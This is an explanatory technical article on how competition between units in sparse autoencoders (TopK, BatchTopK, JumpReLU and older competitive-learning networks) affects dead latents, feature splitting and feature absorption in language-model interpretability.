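# Hard competition between units in sparse dictionaries and its effect on feature splitting and absorption

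## What does it mean for units to compete?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break down the internal activity of another neural network, usually a large language model. It reconstructs each snapshot of that activity as a sum of contributions from a few units in a large dictionary. Ideally, each unit matches one concept that a person would recognise. Concepts found early on include Arabic text and citations in scientific papers (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). In some SAEs, whether a unit switches on depends only on its own value, while in others the units compete for a limited number of places. The difference matters because concepts often nest inside one another, and a unit for a general concept can lose its place to a unit for a narrower one.

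### From activations to latents

Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, the list has 2,304 entries. Most SAE work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. "Starts with S" would be one direction, and a token has that property to the extent that its vector points that way. A concept that the model represents is called a feature.

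Directions at right angles do not interfere with one another, but a space with 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 of them. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. A reading along one direction then also picks up part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. For example, two features can share a single dimension, one on the positive side and one on the negative. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that every purely linear reading then leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A reading that also sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly once they are rare enough.

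Superposition became a popular explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. That explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that image model, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. But many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and the case for superposition looks better there. Even Linsefors, in *I don’t expect superposition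 in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), expects something like it in the residual stream.

An SAE deals with superposition by having many more units than the activation vector has entries. These units are its latents. A latent may or may not match a feature of the studied network, which is why the two words are worth keeping apart. Two equations describe the whole device:

f = σ(Wa + b)

â = Df + c

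Here a is the activation vector. The encoder computes a score for each latent by taking the dot product of a with the latent's row of W and adding the latent's entry in b. The rule σ turns the scores into activities f, most of which are zero. A latent fires when its activity is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction (a column of D) by its activity, then adds the results and a fixed offset c to get the reconstruction â.

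Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared distance between a and â, while keeping the number of latents that fire small. The L0 is the average number of latents that fire per input. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. For a dictionary of a given size, a lower L0 usually means a worse reconstruction, so the designer has to balance the two.

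Researchers can train an SAE without listing the concepts beforehand. A linear probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that they train on labelled activations to detect one concept they already have in mind. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs work best when the concept is unknown, and that simpler methods often beat them when it is known.

### Rules that look at one score

The simplest choice for σ is the ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU alone does little to keep the L0 low, so designers add a penalty to the training loss. This is typically the L1 penalty, the sum of all activities times a constant λ that sets how much sparsity counts. Training can lower this penalty by making every activity smaller while the same latents fire, which makes the reconstruction too weak. This effect is called shrinkage.

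*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, learned in training. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. The penalty now depends on how many latents fire (L0), not how strongly, so it doesn't fall when a latent fires more weakly.

Two made-up inputs, each with scores for four latents, show the difference.

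| Input | Scores | After ReLU | After a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.0, 1.6, 0, 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

On input A, the threshold removes two weak responses, which may only be interference from overlapping directions. A ReLU could also remove them if every latent's bias were 1 lower, but that would shrink the remaining responses from 2.0 to 1.0 and from 1.6 to 0.6. On input B, the threshold sets every latent to zero, including one that was only 0.1 below it, so the reconstruction is just the fixed offset c.

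ReLU and JumpReLU are threshold rules, so whether a latent fires depends only on its own score. If the first latent's score on input A rises from 2.0 to 20, the second latent still fires at 1.6. These rules also don't fix the number of latents that fire. In one experiment in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a JumpReLU SAE had a target of 256 active latents. Noise in the scores lowered the actual number to 122 at one setting and raised it to 30 percent above the target at another.

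### Where competition enters

Latents can compete in selection (which ones may fire), in learning (which ones are updated during training) and in the loss (which ones improve the reconstruction enough to justify their use). The distinction is useful because an SAE with no competition in selection can still have plenty in the loss.

Latents compete in selection when each one's activity depends on the others' scores. The competition is hard if a latent stays active only when its score ranks high enough against the others, and is otherwise set to zero. The standard example is TopK, which keeps the k highest scores for each input and is called winner-take-all when k = 1. BatchTopK applies the same idea across a whole batch of inputs. In soft competition, a rise in one latent's activity lowers the others' without necessarily setting them to zero, as in softmax, which turns scores into positive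 shares that add up to one.

One good reason to make each latent's activation depend on the others is explaining away: evidence that one cause already accounts for counts less towards other causes. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could be the cause. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn looks the same. Similarly, when two features have overlapping directions, either could account for some of the same evidence. For a simple statistical model of such data, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no latent that uses only a single weighted sum of the input can track the exact probability that the feature is present.

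This limit applies to ReLU and JumpReLU latents but not to TopK latents, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on every other latent's score. That is only a weak reason to prefer TopK, since a rule can depend on all the scores and still combine them badly, and ranking them by size is a fairly crude way to weigh evidence. Vafaii and colleagues built a model that comes closer to explaining away. Its latents reduce each other's activity over repeated steps when their directions overlap positively, which is a form of soft competition.

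Competition in learning follows from the decoder equation. The gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to a latent's direction is −2 times the latent's activity times the residual, a − â, so the gradient is zero when the latent is inactive. The latent's encoder row gets no update from the reconstruction error either, because a small change in an inactive latent's score doesn't change the output. On input B, with a threshold of 1, no latent's direction is updated. Under hard competition, a latent can miss its update even with a decent score, because other latents scored higher. A latent that is never selected stops learning altogether, and researchers call it dead.

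Rare features are at a disadvantage even without competition. Vafaii and colleagues show that, for a feature that occurs on its own, the average update to its decoder direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error, a feature that is active one tenth as often gets an average update one tenth the size.

Competition in the loss is the least visible of the three. All latents contribute to one reconstruction, so what one latent can add depends on what the others supply. An L1 penalty strengthens this competition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as "explicit competition", because a latent's activity adds to the loss and must improve the reconstruction enough to make up for it.

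The same thing happens with JumpReLU, for which Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived how training moves a latent's threshold θ. The change depends on 2θ × (d · (a − â)), averaged over inputs on which the latent's score is at the threshold. Here d is the latent's direction, and the dot product measures how much of that direction the reconstruction still lacks. If the average exceeds λ, the threshold falls and the latent fires more often; if it is below λ, the threshold rises.

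As an invented example, let θ be 1 and λ be 0.5. If the reconstruction lacks 0.4 along the latent's direction, the quantity is 0.8, which is above λ, so the threshold falls. Suppose another latent then comes to cover most of what was missing, leaving only 0.1. The quantity drops to 0.2, the threshold rises, and the original latent stops firing on borderline inputs. The two latents compete over the course of training, but on any single input each still fires according to its own score, without being ranked against the other.

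### General and specific concepts

Some features are present only when another, more general feature is. For example, whenever the token "short" appears, so does a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. When the child is present, both features are true of the input, so a faithful description would need a latent for each.

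SAEs depart from that description in two ways. In feature splitting, the much less troublesome of the two, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with an upper-case "L". No single latent covers the letter, but the two latents are easy to find and label, and a classifier that uses both does noticeably better than one that uses either alone. The finer division may even be more useful for some purposes.

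In feature absorption, a general latent looks right but fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower latent represents its direction in those cases. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once separate latents for those appear.

Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of a "starts with S" direction and a direction for the word itself. An SAE can reconstruct it with two latents, one for each direction. Alternatively, the "short" latent's decoder column can contain the sum of both directions, while the encoder keeps the "starts with S" latent inactive on this word. The reconstruction is identical, but it uses one active latent instead of two.

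Chanin and colleagues found this in a trained SAE. One latent detects tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81 (a combined score for false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). But it does not fire on "short", a word that the model can spell and that a linear probe classifies correctly. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction aligns with the probe's only about one fifth as well as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

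An ablation tested whether the model relied on that contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero had a far larger effect on how strongly the model favoured the correct letter over the others than zeroing any other latent. The effect almost disappeared when the "starts with S" component was first removed from the latent's direction. This is good evidence for one latent in one SAE, and stronger than a correlation would be, because the intervention isolates the component that had moved.

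Someone who inspected the "starts with S" latent in the usual way, by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, would see nothing wrong, because every example would start with S. The problem is in the S words on which it doesn't fire, where a latent labelled with a different concept fires instead. Someone who finds both halves of a split letter can recombine them, but to repair an absorbed latent they would first have to know which words are missing. This hardly matters for spelling, but Chanin and colleagues worry about latents that are supposed to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where the missing cases could be the important ones.

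Stricter selection could make the concepts that latents represent cleaner, or it could leave more gaps in them. A rule that lets only the strongest latents fire removes weak responses like the 0.5 and 0.2 on input A, which should make each remaining latent easier to interpret. But "short" does start with S, and when few latents can fire, an SAE saves a place by using one latent for both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues saw something like this trade-off when they compared SAEs with different L0. At low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. At high L0, they caught more cases but were wrong more often. Those SAEs used JumpReLU, though, so the comparison concerns how few latents fire and doesn't show what happens when latents must outrank each other to fire.

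## What did competitive learning and lateral inhibition research find?

In the 1970s and 1980s, decades before SAEs, researchers built networks whose units must outrank each other to fire, mostly to model how a brain could sort what it senses into categories without a teacher. They soon found that some units never learn anything, and that the number of units affects how broad the categories are. SAE researchers have since observed both effects.

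### A rule in which only the winner learns

David Rumelhart and David Zipser studied a simple version of competitive learning in a 1985 paper, which reappeared as a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Each input is a row of lines, some on and some off. Each unit has a positive weight on every line, and its weights add up to 1. A unit's score is the sum of its weights on the lines that are on. The unit with the highest score fires, and the others stay at zero.

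Only the winner learns. It gives up a fraction g of each of its weights, then shares the total equally among the lines that were on:

change in weight = g × (target − old weight)

If n lines are on, the target is 1/n for each of them and 0 for the rest. Here is one invented update with two units, four lines and g = 0.1.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | on | on | off | off | |
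| Unit A before | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Unit B before | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Unit A after | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Unit B after | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Unit A wins and moves a tenth of the way towards the target (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), while unit B stays where it was. Unit A would now win on this input by a wider margin.

This is very nearly k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data points into k groups (this k is unrelated to the k in TopK). The method assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. An online version takes one point at a time and moves only the nearest centre towards it. If a centre moves 1/m of the way on its m-th win, it always sits at the exact mean of the points it has won so far. Rumelhart and Zipser's units move by a fixed fraction instead, so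 recent inputs count for more. Rumelhart and Zipser also worked out that a unit's weights stop changing on average when they equal the mean of the targets for the inputs that the unit wins.

Rumelhart and Zipser's method doesn't match k-means exactly, because k-means picks the nearest centre and they picked the unit with the highest score. The two rules agree when all the weight vectors have the same length, but making each unit's weights add up to 1 doesn't guarantee equal lengths. If there are two input lines and both are on, a unit with weights (1, 0) ties with a unit with weights (0.5, 0.5), although the second fits the input exactly. Later versions, such as the one in Sacouto and Wichert's *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory* (2023), avoid this problem by choosing the winner by distance.

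Rumelhart and Zipser took their learning rule from Christoph von der Malsburg's 1973 model of the visual cortex. Stephen Grossberg analysed a similar system in 1976 and proved that its categories become perfectly stable if the inputs are sparse enough or there are enough units. In Teuvo Kohonen's feature maps, the winning unit's neighbours also learn, and the neighbourhood shrinks during training.

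Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments showed that units specialise under this rule. In one, the lines formed a four-by-four grid and each input switched on two adjacent lines. Two units usually ended up with half of the grid each. Nothing in the network encoded which lines were adjacent, so the units had learned the layout from which lines came on together.

Their letter experiments used the two-letter strings AA, AB, BA and BB, drawn as dots on a grid. With two units, each learned to respond to one letter in one position, so one might fire for AA and AB and the other for BA and BB. With four units, each fired for one whole string, and no unit represented the more general feature "starts with A". This looks like an early case of feature splitting.

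But adding units doesn't always subdivide the old categories. In another experiment, the first letter of each string was A or B and the second was A, B, C or D. With two units, the network sorted the strings by first letter. With four, it sorted them by second letter, so each new category contained strings from both old ones.

A single competition with one winner can't represent letters and whole strings at once, so Rumelhart and Zipser ran several competitions side by side. A small group of units could then find letters while a larger group found whole strings. Rumelhart and Zipser admitted that nothing in the basic rule makes different groups find different features.

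### Units that never win

Frank Rosenblatt ran into the first problem in the 1950s, when he tried to make a perceptron (a simple early neural network) sort patterns into two sets without a teacher. According to Rumelhart and Zipser, the set that started out larger received more reinforcement, grew stronger, and eventually included every pattern. Rosenblatt fixed this by shrinking all the weights a little before strengthening some of them.

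Rumelhart and Zipser's fixed total weight per unit also prevents runaway growth, but a unit can still start with most of its weight on input lines that never come on. Their inputs left many such lines because the letters covered only part of the grid. A unit that starts this way scores low on every input, so it never wins and never learns. These dead units are the older counterpart of dead latents.

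Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies for units that never win. In leaky learning, the losers also move towards the input, but at about a tenth of the winner's rate, which slowly brings the stranded units closer to the inputs. The second remedy makes a unit more sensitive each time it loses and less sensitive each time it wins. In *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), DeSieno objected that leaky learning pulls every unit towards the average of all inputs, and developed the second remedy into a rule that handicaps frequent winners.

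Under DeSieno's rule, each unit keeps a running estimate r of how often it is the nearest to the input. With N units, an equal share would be 1/N, and the rule gives each unit a bonus according to how far it falls short:

bonus = C × (1/N − r)

The unit with the smallest squared distance to the input, after subtracting its bonus, learns. DeSieno's simulations used 15 units and C = 10. A unit that had never won would get a bonus of 0.67, and one that won half the time would get −4.3. The inputs were numbers between 0 and 1, so no squared distance was above 1. The unit that had never won would therefore beat the frequent winner on any input.

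The inputs in these simulations were concentrated near 0, and all 15 units started at 0.5. At one learning rate, plain competitive learning hadn't spread the units properly after 32,000 inputs, while the conscience rule had after 3,200. DeSieno then removed all inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. Without the conscience, only one unit crossed the gap, and it then won every input below 0.2, which was more than half of the inputs. With the conscience, the units spread over both sides of the gap. These are one-dimensional toy problems, but they isolate the failure well because all the units started in the same place and only the competition kept some of them from moving.

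Making all units win equally often makes more sense for compressing data, which was DeSieno's aim, than for finding concepts. If 15 units must each win equally often, a concept present in a fifth of the inputs will take up about three units, while three unrelated concepts, each present in 2 percent, may have to share one. This remedy for dead units can therefore cause both splitting and merging. DeSieno did not test this, but it follows from the goal of equal wins.

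### Circuits that find the winners

The learning rule requires the highest score to be known already. A brain or an analogue chip has no sorting routine, so it has to find that score through lateral inhibition, in which units in one layer suppress each other's activity.

Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa (1988), in *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network*, proved that a network of mutually inhibiting units can find the k highest of N scores. Each unit starts at its score and outputs a signal that approaches +1 if the unit is strongly positive and −1 if it is strongly negative. Every unit inhibits every other with equal strength, and all receive the same constant input, 2k − N, which equals the sum of the signals when k units are at +1 and the other N − k are at −1. If too many units are positive, the inhibition outweighs the constant input and pushes all the units down, and if too few are positive,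 the constant input outweighs the inhibition and pushes them all up.

No unit overtakes another, so the k units left positive are the ones that started highest. With k = 2 and starting values of 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, the first and third units win. All winners end at the same value, so the circuit identifies the highest scores but, unlike TopK, does not preserve their sizes.

The proof requires connections set to suit the number of units. *Dynamically-Adaptive Winner-Take-All Networks* gives an example of a poor match, in which the combined inhibition from 100 units with an inhibitory weight of −0.2 was so strong that the network oscillated wildly. Inhibition has to silence the losers but not the winner. In *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, Lynch, Musco and Parter (2019) studied a model with randomly firing neurons and found that two inhibitory neurons are enough,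 one to silence the losers and the other to keep the winner in place. They proved that a single inhibitory neuron can't do both well.

Randall O'Reilly and Yuko Munakata's models of the cortex approximate the result of the settling process without running it. *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning* (Rafati and Noelle, 2019) describes the procedure, which finds the scores ranked k and k + 1, picks a level between them (a quarter of the way down from the higher one), and subtracts that level from every score. In the earlier example, input A's scores were 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With k = 2, the level is 1.325, which leaves the first two units positive, at 0.675 and 0.275, and the others negative.

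The level works like a shared threshold that changes with each input. If the third score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the level rises to 1.575 and the second unit's output drops from 0.275 to 0.025. The second unit still wins, but narrowly. The output of a JumpReLU latent with the same score would not have changed.

Depending on rivals in this way adds computing power. Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, compared winner-take-all competition with threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a fixed level and 0 otherwise. Any feedforward circuit of threshold gates that finds the highest of N numbers needs at least N(N − 1)/2 + N gates, or about 128 million for the scores of 16,000 latents. A single k-winners gate, fed with suitable weighted sums, can compute any yes-or-no function of on-off inputs. The proof, which Maass also gives in *Neural Computation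 with Winner-Take-All as the only Nonlinear Operation*, turns each threshold test into a comparison between two sums, so that the rank of one sum gives the number of tests passed.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose two lines can each be on or off, and three units compete for one place. The units' scores are t + 2, 2t + 1.5 and 3t, where t is the number of lines that are on.

| Lines on | Unit X | Unit Y | Unit Z | Winner |
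|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | X |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | Y |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | Z |

Unit Y fires when exactly one line is on, which no single threshold gate can detect. When the second line comes on, Y stops firing even though its own score rises, because Z's score rises more. This is useful if Y is supposed to detect "exactly one", but if it is supposed to detect "at least one", it misses the case where its score is highest.

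Maass's results concern what a circuit can compute with well-chosen weights. They don't show that training will find those weights, or that a unit will end up with the intended meaning.

### Inhibition that grows with coincidence

In the circuits so far, every unit inhibits every other equally. In a network that Peter Földiák described in 1990, each pair of units learns how strongly to inhibit each other. After each input, the inhibition between units i and j changes by

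η × (yᵢyⱼ − p²)

where y is 1 if a unit fires and 0 if it doesn't, η is a learning rate, and p is the rate at which every unit is meant to fire. Two independent units that each fire on a tenth of inputs will fire together on about 1 percent of them, and the inhibition between them then stays the same on average. If they fire together on 3 percent, it grows. If they never do, it shrinks. The rule is called anti-Hebbian, because Hebbian learning strengthens excitation between units that fire together, and this rule strengthens inhibition.

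Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a line of sparse coding networks back to Földiák. These networks all use learned lateral inhibition to make their units' outputs less correlated. Several units can still fire on one input, as long as they don't keep firing in the same combinations.

Földiák's rule would push accurate detectors of a parent feature and its child to inhibit each other. This is an inference from the rule, which was not about hierarchies of concepts, and not an experimental result. Suppose the parent is present in 10 percent of inputs and the child in 1 percent, and the child never occurs without the parent. If both units are accurate, they fire together on 1 percent of inputs, while independence predicts 0.1 percent. Two units with those firing rates can't fire together on more than 1 percent of inputs, so a rule that compares coincidences with what independence predicts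 would increase their mutual inhibition as strongly as it could for any such pair.

If the inhibition grows strong enough, it silences one of the two units when both features are present. If it silences the parent's unit, that unit would still fire on the parent's other cases but not on the child's, which is the same gap that absorption leaves. The rule can't distinguish two units that redundantly detect one thing from two that correctly detect related things, because both pairs fire together too often.

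Experiments that reward decorrelation don't settle whether competition leaves gaps in general units. Le (2015), in *Sparse Code Formation with Linear Inhibition*, added learned inhibition to a sparse autoencoder for images, with stronger inhibition between more correlated units. With 1,600 units, the accuracy of a classifier trained on its outputs rose from 73.96 to 76.02 percent. This gain is modest, and a classifier can do well even if a general unit has gaps, because it can use the narrower units to identify the missing cases.

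### From prototypes to latents

SAEs with hard competition show nearly the same specialisation and dead units as competitive learning networks, because in both only the winning units learn from an input.

With one winner, the output is one-hot, a single 1 among zeros. Sacouto and Wichert point out that such a code can't express partial similarity, because two inputs either have the same winner or their codes share no active unit, however alike the inputs are. By contrast, an SAE with an L0 of 59 can give "short" and "sharp" some of the same latents and some different ones.

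The units also learn from different signals. A winner in competitive learning moves towards the whole input, so it becomes a prototype, the average of the inputs it wins. An SAE latent instead learns from the error left in the shared reconstruction, so it can specialise in one component of many inputs while other latents represent the rest. The two learning rules coincide only when the SAE has one winner, fixes that winner's activity at 1 and has no offset, which makes its decoder update exactly the online k-means step.

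That special case is a useful reference point for absorption. With a single winner, the unit for "short" has to include the "starts with S" direction because no other unit is active to supply it, and every other narrow prototype has to include its parent's direction for the same reason. In k-sparse autoencoders, which combined selection by rank with a shared reconstruction, several latents can fire at once. A separate latent can then supply the parent's direction, but only if it is among those selected.

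## How do TopK and BatchTopK choose which latents fire?

TopK lets k latents fire on each input, while BatchTopK lets an average of k latents fire per input across a batch. This change removes most of the competition between latents on the same input.

### Selection by rank before language models

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on images with selection by rank as the only nonlinearity. The network scores its units and adds up their directions as an SAE does, but it first sets all but the k highest scores to zero. Training passes the reconstruction error back through only these k units. The encoder and decoder share their weights, so the directions of the other units don't change for that input.

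Ranking by score is a shortcut, because the k highest-scoring directions are not always the k that reconstruct the input best. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which the shortcut is safe. Take an input that is an exact sum of k unit-length directions from the dictionary, with strengths between z_min and z_max, and let μ be the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two directions. The other active directions can lower a correct unit's score by at most kμz_max, and they can raise a wrong unit's score to at most kμz_max. The correct units therefore come out on top if

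kμ ≤ z_min / (2 × z_max)

With k = 32 and equal strengths, this condition requires that no two directions overlap by more than 1/64, or about 0.016. But the Welch bound implies that if a dictionary has 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, at least one pair overlaps by 0.019 or more. So the proof does not apply to an SAE of that size. Ranking may still work well on most inputs, since the condition covers the worst case.

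Makhzani and Frey also had dead units. When they trained with k = 15 on handwritten digits, a few units captured groups of similar images early on, much as in k-means, and then kept being selected. To address this, they started with k = 100, so that every unit had a good chance of learning, and lowered k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

A year later, *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) made inputs compete for units, rather than the reverse. Each unit keeps its activity only on the few percent of inputs in the batch where that activity is highest. Despite the name, many units can be active on one input. Every unit learns from every batch, so none can die. After training, Makhzani and Frey switched off the competition and used the plain ReLU outputs.

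The table shows three rules applied to the earlier inputs A and B, treated as a batch of two. In the winner-take-all autoencoder, each unit keeps its activation on one of the two inputs.

| Rule | A: 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.2 | B: 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 | Latents that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.6, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 |
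| Winner-take-all autoencoder | 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | all four |

The winner-take-all autoencoder keeps every unit alive here but leaves input B with no active unit. It also makes all units fire equally often, so a common feature will tend to take up several units, the same drawback as in DeSieno's conscience rule.

### TopK in sparse autoencoders

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought selection by rank to large language models. Its TopK SAE has a separate encoder and decoder, and its main training loss is the reconstruction error. It needs no L1 penalty because k limits how many latents fire. Dropping the penalty removes the cause of shrinkage and the need to tune λ to get the desired L0.

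At the same L0, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than the ReLU SAEs of the time, and the gap widened as dictionaries grew. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced those activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and adjusting only their activities to minimise the error. The activities rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Bal repeated the test in a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) and measured an average rise of 22.5 percent with an L1 penalty and almost no change with TopK. However, in Gao and colleagues' experiment the adjustment closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest of TopK's advantage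 must come from which latents fire or which directions they have learned.

If a latent in the top k makes the reconstruction worse, it gets an update that lowers its score on similar inputs, but latents outside the top k get no update, even if they would have improved the reconstruction. This may be why TopK SAEs overfit to k. Gao and colleagues found that letting slightly more than k latents fire after training still reduced the error, but letting many more fire made it substantially worse. Training on two values of k at once fixed this, but made reconstruction at the original k slightly worse.

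### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the latents in Gao and colleagues' SAEs died, meaning they didn't fire once in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents by initializing each latent's encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction and by adding an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a training signal.

The auxiliary loss works on what the living latents have failed to reconstruct, the residual e = a − â. The SAE picks the dead latents with the highest scores, usually 512 of them, and decodes them into a second reconstruction, ê. The training loss then includes

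α × ‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. Dead latents thus learn to supply whatever is missing, and once their scores are high enough they start to win ordinary places. This is a more targeted remedy than leaky learning. In the 16-million-latent SAE, only 7 percent of latents were dead, though that is still more than a million. The method remains in use. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to a design in which latents from different layers of a language model compete for one pool of places.

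Latents can also be dead before training starts, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, discovered. They split each score into two parts, where w is the latent's encoder row and m is the average activation vector:

score = w · m + w · (a − m)

The first part is the same for every input. If m is large, a latent that points away from m has a negative score on every input, so a ReLU always sets its activation to zero. A latent that points only slightly towards m has positive scores but always scores lower than those that point more directly at m. In the extreme case, the same k latents fire on every input.

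Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of m divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The share of latents that never win a place at the start of training is approximately

Φ(t − 4.26/γ)

when 100,000 inputs are tested. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and t is the point that a fraction k/N of a normal distribution exceeds, with N the number of latents. Setting t to 0 gives the share whose scores are always negative. Take 8,192 latents, k = 64 and a γ of 15, which is about the value for the protein model AlphaFold3. The formula then implies that 39 percent of latents have negative scores on every input and that 98 percent never win.

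The auxiliary loss helps latents whose scores are positive but too low to be selected. It doesn't help those whose scores are always negative, presumably because the ReLU sets them to zero in the second reconstruction too. They recover only as the SAE's bias slowly learns the average activation, which can take too long to be practical. Subtracting the average beforehand works much better. In AlphaFold3, it cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98 percent to under 5 percent, without any auxiliary loss.

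Competition does not always cause dead latents under TopK, and the worst cases come mostly from the data. Dead latents are easier to avoid with language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

A latent can have the right decoder direction and still not fire, because the encoder's scores determine which latents fire. In one of Bal's toy SAEs, which recovered the known features poorly, the latent whose decoder direction best matched a feature never fired for it in 17 of 22 cases. Most of those 17 matches were loose, but one had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the usual threshold for counting a feature as found.

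### Sharing places across a batch

Gao and colleagues themselves noted as a limitation that TopK gives every token exactly k latents, however much information it carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number vary between inputs. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k highest scores across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. In the table, the four highest scores are 2.0, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, so input A gets three latents and input B gets one. The third latent now learns from input A, which it didn't under TopK.

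In trained BatchTopK SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few were mainly beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information.

BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK for the same average number of active latents (L0). On Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every L0 tested. But when the reconstructions replaced the model's activations, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the lowest L0, 16. Bussmann and colleagues didn't check whether the latents were as easy to interpret. Unlike JumpReLU, BatchTopK lets the designer set L0 directly.

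One possible drawback of BatchTopK is that latents compete across the whole batch on raw activation size. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, describe an "activation lottery", in which latents that fire rarely but very strongly crowd out latents that fire often at moderate strength. They limited each batch's competition to a pool of latents that were active across the batch. In the small language model Pythia-160M, a small pool made it easier to detect known concepts from a few latents and reduced absorption, but made reconstruction modestly worse. This fits the lottery explanation but doesn't establish it. They also planned a test on artificial data with known features, but their modified SAEs trained too poorly on that data for the test to be conclusive.

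### Is BatchTopK competitive?

Under BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. If input B's second score were 0.6 instead of 0.3, that latent would fire instead of the third latent on input A. This would be awkward for anyone using the SAE, since the same sentence could get different descriptions in different batches.

Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest activity that BatchTopK keeps in each of many batches and use the average as the threshold for every latent. This is now the usual practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as part of the method, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does much the same. If the threshold is 0.4, the first three latents fire on input A and the first fires on input B, whatever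 else is in the batch. After training, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold, and other latents active on the same input cannot stop a latent from firing.

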